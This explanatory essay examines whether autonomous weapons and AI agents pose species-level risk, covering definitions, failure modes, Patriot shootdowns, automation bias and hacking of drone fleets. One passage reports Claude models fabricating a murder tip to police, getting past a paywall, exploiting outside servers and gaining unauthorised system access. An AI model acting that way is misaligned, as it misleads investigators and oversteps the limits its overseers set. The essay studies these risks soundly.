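# Whether autonomous weapons and other systems that replace human judgement threaten humanity as a species

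## What these systems are and what counts as a risk to the species

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old, but cheap drones and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have made them central to military planning in the 2020s. Companies and governments also use AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. Some researchers and campaigners argue that such systems could cause a global catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and that people should refuse to build the most dangerous ones. Critics reply that a weapon can be terrible without threatening humanity as a whole.

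### Selecting and attacking

The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, and not on what the machine is made of or how intelligent it is. The US Department of Defense applies the same test in its Directive 3000.09, which has governed American policy since 2012 and covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interprets this wording literally. On that reading, software that picks targets and orders other machines to strike them is an autonomous weapon too, even if it runs only on a server.

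People who agree on the words still disagree about what they cover, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "select". If a soldier sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a particular valley and it finds one, it is not obvious whether the soldier or the drone selected that tank.

Militaries describe the human role in these systems as a position relative to a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop can only interrupt, and a person out of the loop does neither. Here are six systems on that scale, with the AI agent last because its place depends on how its users set it up.

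| System | What a person settles | What the machine settles | Place of the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting recommender | Whether to strike each proposed target | Which targets to propose | In the loop |
| Ship's close-in gun | When to switch the gun on and off | Whether a radar track is an incoming missile, and when to fire | On the loop |
| Drone that homes without a radio link | The target, or in some models only the search area | The final approach, and in some models the target | In the loop until the link ends, then out |
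| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The launch, the area and the kind of target | Which radar to dive on, and when | Usually out of the loop after launch |
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Only whether enough weight is pressing on it | Out of the loop |
| AI agent | The goal and the permissions | The plan and most of the steps | On or out of the loop |

The scale measures human involvement, not sophistication. A landmine contains no computer, yet it may explode years after the soldier who laid it has died. The targeting recommender may run on the most advanced AI in the table, but as long as a person decides on each strike, it is not an autonomous weapon and is usually called a decision-support system.

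Autonomous weapons are not new. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace "fire and forget" weapons back to the sound-homing torpedoes of the Second World War. Dozens of navies have used automatic close-in guns for years, they write, and they cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator. The existence of autonomous weapons therefore cannot by itself be the danger. But the older ones mostly work in narrow settings, such as around a warship in battle, where nearly everything that approaches fast and low is a threat, unlike what moves through a town.

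Evidence of autonomous attacks on people is thinner. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya with no operator in control. Drones capable of full autonomy have reportedly flown in Ukraine too, but Maas and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether anyone used them in that mode. CSIS writes at one point that no one has fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to strike, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safer reading is that partial autonomy has become routine and full autonomy remains rare.

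The same paper explains that armies want more autonomy because a drone that can finish its mission alone solves two problems. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. Hitting one target with one small attack drone also typically occupies a team of three to six people.

### Substituting for human judgement

A machine can replace a soldier without replacing the soldier's judgement. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Warfare* programme, run by the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, aims to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". A remotely piloted drone already does that, and it leaves the judgement with the pilot. Maas and colleagues describe an extreme case, the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020. The assassins used a machine gun whose operator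 sat more than 1,000 miles away, and AI reportedly corrected the aim for a signal delay of over a second and a half. No human gunner could have made that correction, but people chose the target and fired the gun.

A machine replaces human judgement when it settles a question that a person would otherwise have weighed. For example, an officer deciding whether a radar track approaching a warship is hostile looks at its speed, height and heading, and at whether it answers a friendly code. The officer may also recall that an airliner is due on that route, or that the crisis eased this morning. An automatic system compares the track with criteria, and treats it as hostile if it is fast enough, is getting closer and does not answer the code. Somebody used judgement to write those criteria, perhaps years earlier and for tracks in general, but nobody now asks whether this track is an exception. If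 the system learned from examples, nobody may even have written the criteria down.

A machine can also replace a person's judgement while the person still formally makes the decision. Someone who approves a long list of recommended targets at a few seconds each is in the loop but may contribute very little. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. This is why many critics ask for meaningful human control, in which a person has enough understanding, time and power to intervene that the decision to use force is really theirs.

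American policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make it more specific in a draft defence bill. The bill would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the system records how it selected its targets. These requirements are useful, but a weapon could probably meet all of them and still act too fast for its supervisor to form a judgement.

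### Thresholds of harm

Writers on this subject use "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, two early theorists of global risk, suggested that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, while one with ten million deaths, or ten trillion dollars in losses, would. They did not classify events between those levels. Maas and colleagues needed a threshold within that range because scenarios for military AI often end with hundreds of thousands or a few million deaths. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a directly connected series of events, that kills at least one million people across several regions of the world within minutes to several years.

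Under the regional condition, a government that used armed drones to kill two million of its own citizens would not have caused a global catastrophe in this sense. The threshold classifies events by their reach, so it is a poor guide to how wicked they are.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, or permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but never regain control of their future. A disaster that kills a million people falls far short of any of these. A million people are roughly one in 8,000 of those now alive, and ten million are one in 800. The Second World War killed more than fifty million, yet the world's population was larger in 1950 than in 1940.

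An argument can therefore succeed at one threshold and fail at the next. Suppose that a swarm, a large group of coordinated drones, could kill 100,000 people in a city. Maas and colleagues report that participants in the debate discuss this figure. Ten such attacks, spread over several regions, would be a global catastrophe by their definition, and a hundred would kill ten million people. Killing everyone would take the equivalent of about 80,000. The later attacks would also be harder than the first, because survivors scatter and hide, defenders adapt, and the dead would include the people who build and launch the drones. Proof that a swarm can devastate a city thus gives little support to the claim that swarms could end the species. That claim needs a mechanism that keeps working without an industry to supply it, or one that kills people nobody targeted.

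Judging a collapse also means asking whether the survivors could rebuild, which depends only partly on how many people died. Disempowerment cannot be measured in deaths. An AI system, or a small group in command of one, might in principle take lasting control with few casualties, while a war could kill a billion people and leave the rest free to govern themselves. Believing that the fear of killer drones is overblown is therefore no reason to dismiss the fear of losing control, or vice versa.

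### The argument in premises

The case for forgoing these systems comes in many versions. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

1. Autonomy is spreading in weapons and in other systems that make weighty decisions.
2. Such systems sometimes act in ways that their makers and users did not predict.
3. Attackers can hack them.
4. Speed and numbers remove the chance to notice errors and correct them.
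5. So the harm could be catastrophic.
6. So people should not build some of these systems at all.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims of fact, and a reader could accept them all without concluding that a catastrophe is possible, because none of them establishes how much harm a failure could do. A national fleet of driverless lorries might be widespread, unpredictable, hackable and fast, and a failure could kill a great many people, but the harm lorries can do is limited. Several things could raise such a limit. A single fault or attack could make many units fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The system could be linked to something that is already catastrophic, above all nuclear weapons. A small error could also set off escalation, in which a crisis or war grows in violence or scope whether or not anyone intends it.

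The final step in the argument is that the danger justifies not building these systems. This assumes that testing, better security and human approval would not reduce the danger enough. It also assumes that abstaining would not simply give the advantage to less careful builders, and opponents dispute this second assumption most strongly. The CSIS paper says armed forces should study how autonomous systems fail and what risks they carry, but it argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while others deliberate.

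Among those who argue that autonomous weapons threaten humanity, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes the largest claims about how much destruction they could cause. The institute's "Slaughterbots" campaigns of 2017 and 2021 depicted terror attacks with tiny explosive drones. According to Maas and colleagues, Aguirre thinks swarms built to kill people could match the destruction of Hiroshima more cheaply than a nuclear strike, and could be scaled up to cause extreme global destruction. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study catastrophic risks, accept that a large enough swarm could cause a global catastrophe but think broad instability is more likely. Turchin doubits that swarms would ever threaten the species' existence, though he thinks they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in an extensive world war. AI researchers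 have made a similar case against fully autonomous agents, but they worry more about loss of control than firepower.

Maas and colleagues are more sceptical. They judge that autonomous weapons on their own are unlikely to reach even the one-million threshold in the near term, and they see significantly more danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. Part of their reasoning rested on a 2019 forecast of modest military drone purchases. The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast obsolete, so this part of their argument is weaker than it was in 2023. They also quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most military uses of AI to be away from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training.

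Many opponents of autonomous weapons object that such weapons may break the laws of war, or that killing by machine violates human dignity. These objections have dominated the treaty talks. They would stand even if no swarm of such weapons ever killed a million people, but they do not show a risk to the species.

### American adoption in 2026

The spread of autonomy is the easiest of the premises to check, and the United States supplied a good deal of evidence for it in 2026. In April its Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean, set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the new body will use "autonomous, semiautonomous and unmanned platforms and systems" against drug cartels and will also help in natural disasters.

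For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office set up in 2025 to buy and adopt drones faster. DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* reports that the group received $225.9 million the year before, so the request was for about 240 times as much. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, puts the request for all drone and counter-drone spending at close to $74 billion. That total includes remotely piloted drones and defences against drones as well as autonomous systems, so it is a better measure of the shift to unmanned warfare than of the replacement of human judgement.

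The group's new money had also only been requested, and nearly all of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The bill's passage was still in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). If the bill failed, the programme would slow but probably not end. Smith (2026) reported in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones and autonomy. Senate appropriators also proposed adding about $92 billion to the ordinary defence budget for priorities that include drones.

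In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Senate committee that wanted firmer human supervision also urged the military, in the same draft bill, to "maximize uses" of the technology. Russia has a specialised drone command, which a statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March described as a new structure for fielding autonomous capability at scale.

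On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a separate US Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, for the whole military rather than a single region (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In April he had spoken only of a "sub-unified" command, which would sit within an existing one. The new organisation would be the country's twelfth combatant command, equal in rank to those that run operations in Europe or the Pacific, and it needs legislation from Congress.

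The officials in charge of the project set its timetable in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported on in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the officials wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

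## Why autonomous systems fail in unexpected ways and supervisors miss it

Rapid adoption worries people partly because autonomous systems usually, but not always, do what their users intend. Scharre (2016), who had earlier helped to set the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, thinks a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but nobody can test every condition, so its users cannot tell exactly where the safe ones end. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* therefore calls it a common misunderstanding that such systems are simply unpredictable. For example, if a drone mistakes ambulances for armoured cars at dusk, a commander who knows this can ground it at dusk, but otherwise has no reason to.

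### Sources of surprise

Many failures begin when a system meets conditions unlike those in which its makers trained or tested it. Most image recognition programs learn from examples, adjusting millions of internal numbers until their answers match the labels on the training pictures. This process doesn't determine what a program should do with a new kind of picture, but an ordinary one still gives an answer, often with high confidence. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which such programs identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines.

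Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the weakness remains. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance can drop quickly outside the training data, even when a person would think the change irrelevant. Engineers call this brittleness, and testing can make it worse. Suppose a developer trains a targeting model on data from many climates, but tests it only in temperate parts of Europe and adjusts it after each test. The adjustments gradually fit the model to Europe. It then does badly in the tropics, which were covered in its training but not in its tests.

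Software that doesn't learn can also be brittle. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The engineers knew that the date line existed, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

Surprises also come from the goals a system is given, because people leave things they take for granted out of their instructions. A human subordinate usually fills the gaps with common sense. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled in the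 form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes an October report in which Anthropic explained that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nobody had thought to forbid inventing evidence for a murder investigation. In other cases in the same report, Claude models exploited bugs in servers outside the company or got past a paywall to reach data. It is harder to blame a missing instruction for those cases, because a paywall is a fairly clear sign to stop.

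Anthropic's testers had taken other things for granted. In three incidents the company disclosed in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A weapon's instructions can have similar gaps. A loitering munition that attacks any radar in its area will attack one on a hospital roof unless its makers anticipated that case.

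The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine two properties. Their parts interact in more ways than anyone can foresee, and they are tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part spreads before people can step in.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. The reactor shut itself down, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing about 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours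 and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but they had not foreseen the combination. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that systems containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves exactly as its designers intended. War makes this more likely, because opposing systems may react to each other quickly and the enemy is looking for weaknesses.

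Perrow's theory is limited because it gives no accident rate. An accident that is inevitable "sooner or later" could happen every year or once in a thousand years. Careful organisations also do much better than careless ones. Scharre notes that NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but this took teams of engineers a great deal of work for about 500,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. The most rigorous commercial testing leaves between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per thousand lines, which would mean 2,000 to 10,000 errors in the F-35, though most would probably never matter.

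### How much a system can do before someone stops it

Errors in a toaster and a bomber may have the same cause but do very different amounts of harm. Scharre therefore separates the probability of a failure from what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings, the system's speed, range and ammunition, and how long the correction takes. He compares four anti-radar weapons, two of them hypothetical.

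| Weapon | What a person approves | How long it can fly | What happens if it mistakes other objects for enemy radars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM homing missile | An attack on one known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes | It hits one wrong target, close to the intended one |
| Harpy loitering munition | An attack somewhere in a wide area | More than two and a half hours | It hits one wrong target anywhere in that area |
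| Radar-hunting drone with remote approval (hypothetical) | Each strike | Many hours | It may hit one wrong target before its controller stops it |
| Fully autonomous radar-hunting drone (hypothetical) | The mission | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | It keeps hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

All four could use the same sensor and software, with the same flaw. The person who approves each strike might well approve the first wrong one, so human approval mainly prevents the error from being repeated.

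On this account, the false murder tip was corrected very slowly but posed very little hazard. The model sent it on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. In Scharre's terms, it lowered the hazard because it could not yet rely on a quick correction.

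An army also has to consider how many copies of a system are running at once. A software flaw in one drone is probably in every drone of that type, so Scharre recommends adding up the damage the whole fleet could do.

### Ten thousand copies of one mistake

If an army sends out 10,000 drones and each has a 0.001 chance of making one wrongful attack, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. This average is the same whether or not the drones' faults are correlated, but correlation changes the standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically falls from the average.

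If the faults are independent, such as a loose wire in one drone and a cracked lens in another, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Roughly 96% of operations would have between 4 and 16 wrongful attacks, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in ten million. If instead a single fault triggers all the drones together, nothing goes wrong in 999 operations out of 1,000, and in the remaining one there are 10,000 wrongful attacks. The standard deviation is then 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

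Real fleets would fall between these extremes. If N is the number of drones, p each one's chance of a wrongful attack and ρ the correlation between any two drones' faults, the standard deviation of the number of wrongful attacks is √(Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)). A correlation of only 0.01 raises it from about 3 to about 32. In a large fleet, even a slight tendency to fail together therefore adds more to the variation than independent faults do.

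A shared fault is also harder to discover beforehand. Independent faults would cause about ten wrongful attacks in the first operation, and engineers would start fixing the faults. With the shared fault, the army could run 100 operations and still have a 90% chance of no wrongful attacks.

Backup systems can also fail together. In 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

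By this arithmetic, a rare fault could turn into a massacre, but the harm would still have an upper limit. If each of the 10,000 wrongful attacks killed three people, 30,000 would die, far fewer than the million deaths of a global catastrophe. To reach a million, each drone would have to kill 100 people, or the attacks would have to set off something larger.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the best-documented case of a highly automated weapon attacking the wrong target, the American Patriot air defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's radar detects an object, and software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, not the object itself, as MIT Technology Review explained in 2005. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic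 mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the official British summary, explains that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and that the Tornado's descent fitted them.

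The battery sent the automatic "friend or foe" signal and got no reply. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could not check the simpler unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers also lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

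The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another accident. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders now kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher fires once it is ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its own seeker and apparently found a US Navy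 F-18. It shot down the aircraft and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", because the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It blamed the shootdowns on a complex chain of failures. The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air defence units shared too little information. The operating procedure was also largely automatic, and the crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

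If software mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights produce about four false alarms. If nine real missiles also set off alarms, almost a third of the alarms are false. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the risks of automating air defence, and the shootdowns did not surprise him. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is much more crowded and objects are harder to identify. He thought the army trusted the machine naively and did not understand that supervising it is a different job from operating it. Training later improved, and crews learned to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

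Three people died in these two incidents, far short of a catastrophe. The toll stayed low partly because higher-level commanders could intervene between launches. After the F-18 was shot down, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and they fired no more missiles in that campaign.

### Why a supervisor is a weak safeguard

A supervisor needs more than the ability to stop a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Control can fail at any of these steps, or because there is too little time to react. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but everything on their screen indicated that they should shoot.

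People struggle to pay attention when nothing happens. After the shootdowns, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can do this reliably. People who only watch a system also lose the skills and the awareness of the situation that they would need to take over. A more reliable machine can make this worse, because it gives them fewer chances to practise and more reason to relax. Hawley concludes that a badly trained crew leaves the army with "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

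*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to a machine, using 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. In most test rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

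Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People switched more often for the AI than for a human when the adviser was still in testing, but less often when the adviser had been extensively tested, so the results don't show a general preference for machines.

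The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than its size suggests. Its main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so those who were guessing may have been wise to take advice. The results are better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often that reliance does harm.

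*Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 people, comes closer to the supervisor's real task. Participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, and accepted each one or flagged it as wrong. Their attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of how well they did. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, who relied too much on the AI's figures.

By contrast, people in an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A supervisor with both tendencies may override the AI when it is right and stop checking carefully when it is confidently wrong.

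The most disputed example in war is Lavender, an Israeli system that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among the military AI already in use. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He wrote that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though an earlier sample check had found that about one identification in ten was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

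The Israeli army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that people made the final decisions, but they disagree about how much those people checked. If Abraham's sources are right, the people who approved the targets added very little judgement.

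### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

People make terrible mistakes in war, and some commit atrocities on purpose. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots could therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He wrote in a 2015 IEEE Spectrum article that they could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban was premature. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. In Arkin's view, it only has to do better than the people it replaces.

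Much of this is persuasive. Engineers can run the same program through thousands of simulated battles, which no army could do with a soldier, and when they find an error they can correct it in every copy. The American military puts both crewed and autonomous weapons through safety reviews, according to a 2017 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University. Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people in normal conditions. Even Hawley favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where human operators could not keep up.

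Arkin's argument is strongest for familiar tasks in familiar surroundings, where tests resemble actual use. It is weaker in a new war against an enemy trying to create situations the testers never imagined. Testing also has to happen early. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract.

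The larger difficulty is that weapons that make fewer mistakes on average can still cause a worse disaster. Suppose that 10,000 soldiers each have a 0.001 chance of making a wrongful attack in an operation, and that they err independently. The 10,000 drones that replace them are ten times more reliable but share one fault, so they all fail together. The soldiers make ten wrongful attacks per operation on average and the drones make one. But once in 10,000 operations all the drones attack wrongly, which independent soldiers would practically never do. Someone who wants to reduce civilian deaths in a typical war should therefore choose the drones, though the soldiers might be the better choice for avoiding the largest possible disaster.

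Soldiers don't act fully independently of one another either. Patriot crews had all been trained to trust the machine, and a criminal order or a shared hatred has often led whole armies to attack civilians. Still, some soldiers hesitate or refuse, and thousands of people rarely make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. Armies could give drones some of that variety by using several independently written programs and installing updates in stages. They could also limit how far each drone can fly and how much it carries. These measures would reduce the harm in the worst case, but they would make drones more expensive and less useful in battle.

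## How hacking could turn autonomous systems against people

An attacker who finds a fault in an autonomous system can keep it secret, then trigger it across a whole fleet at once, when it will do the most harm. The same fault would otherwise appear at a random moment, usually a quiet one. Because the attacker may be waiting for a war, years of safe operation are only weak evidence that the fleet is safe from hacking.

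### Where an outsider can interfere

An attacker can try to disable a machine, misdirect it or take it over. A misdirected machine continues its own task but acts on false information, whereas after a takeover the attacker sets the task. What the attacker gains depends largely on where they get in.

| Point of entry | How an outsider interferes | What the attacker can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio link | Drowns out the operator's signal or imitates it | Usually disabling, but takeover if the machine accepts a false command |
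| Satellite navigation | Drowns out the satellites' signals or sends false ones | Disabling or misdirection |
| Sensors | Presents decoys, or patterns that the software misreads | Misdirection |
| Training data | Plants examples that teach the software a hidden habit | Disabling or misdirection at a moment of the attacker's choosing |
| Updates and suppliers | Changes the software before it reaches the machines | Any of the three, possibly across a whole fleet |
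| Operators' accounts | Logs in with a stolen or guessed password | Takeover of whatever the operator controls |

An attacker generally has to be within range of the machines to interfere with their radio links, satellite signals or sensors. But an attacker who compromises training data, updates or accounts can affect thousands of machines at once, even from another continent.

In July 2025 unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distribute "1001", Russian software for converting consumer drones to military use in Ukraine. They put false messages on operators' terminals and then shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. SC Media reports that almost 200,000 Russian drones had the software by March 2025.

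The developers said that the hackers had not altered the software itself. According to an analysis published by Tufts University, the developers checked what they had installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. If the victims' own account is right, the hackers reached the supplier of a huge fleet but only interrupted its deliveries. Later that month, hackers claimed to have attacked Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker, but The Record could not verify the claim, and the company said its work continued.

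### Jamming and the loss of recall

Jamming overwhelms a receiver with a strong signal on the frequencies it uses. Spoofing imitates a real satellite, so the receiver calculates the wrong position, as WTOP explains.

If a drone takes orders by radio, an enemy can jam the link to stop it or imitate the operator to hijack it. Designers can prevent both by letting the drone finish its mission with the radio off, but then nobody can call it back if the target turns out to be a school bus or the two sides agree a ceasefire while it is in the air.

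A compromise would be a drone that ignores everything except a coded order to abort. The enemy can jam that order too, so the designer still has to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal. If it turns back, the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer. Most armies at war would probably have it carry on instead, even though they could then recall it only where the enemy isn't jamming. A limit on flight time is a useful safeguard because it needs no signal.

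Turning off a drone's radio doesn't prevent misdirection, because many drones navigate by satellite. In 2026 Ukraine was launching drones at oil refineries near St Petersburg almost daily, and some ended up in Finland and the Baltic states, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). One crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later others came down in Latvia and on the chimney of an Estonian power plant, without disrupting the electricity supply. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński think Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause (*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, 2026). According to DW, a NATO fighter later shot down another drone over Estonia, whose military reported heavy spoofing and jamming at the time.

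It is less clear whether Russia aimed the drones at anything. Lithuania's foreign minister says that Russia redirects them deliberately. In May, two drones crashed near the same Latvian oil facility on consecutive days. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian military experts suspect spoofing and AI were used together. They have not proved it, and jamming alone would also send drones astray. If the minister is right, Russia has turned Ukrainian drones against third parties without breaking into any software.

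### How secure American weapons are

The best-known public evidence on the security of weapons is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reviewed tests in which Pentagon staff played the attacker. Using fairly simple tools, the testers took control of weapon systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. They routinely found flaws that could wreck a mission in "nearly all" the weapons under development, according to FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says* (2018). Officials in charge of the weapons believed them to be secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

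These findings are old, and GAO cautioned in the full report that engineers might fix a flaw before a weapon entered service. It did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were autonomous. But GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, since some programmes had not done any tests. It also concluded that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation" of systems whose designers had neglected cybersecurity (Axios, *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems*, 2018).

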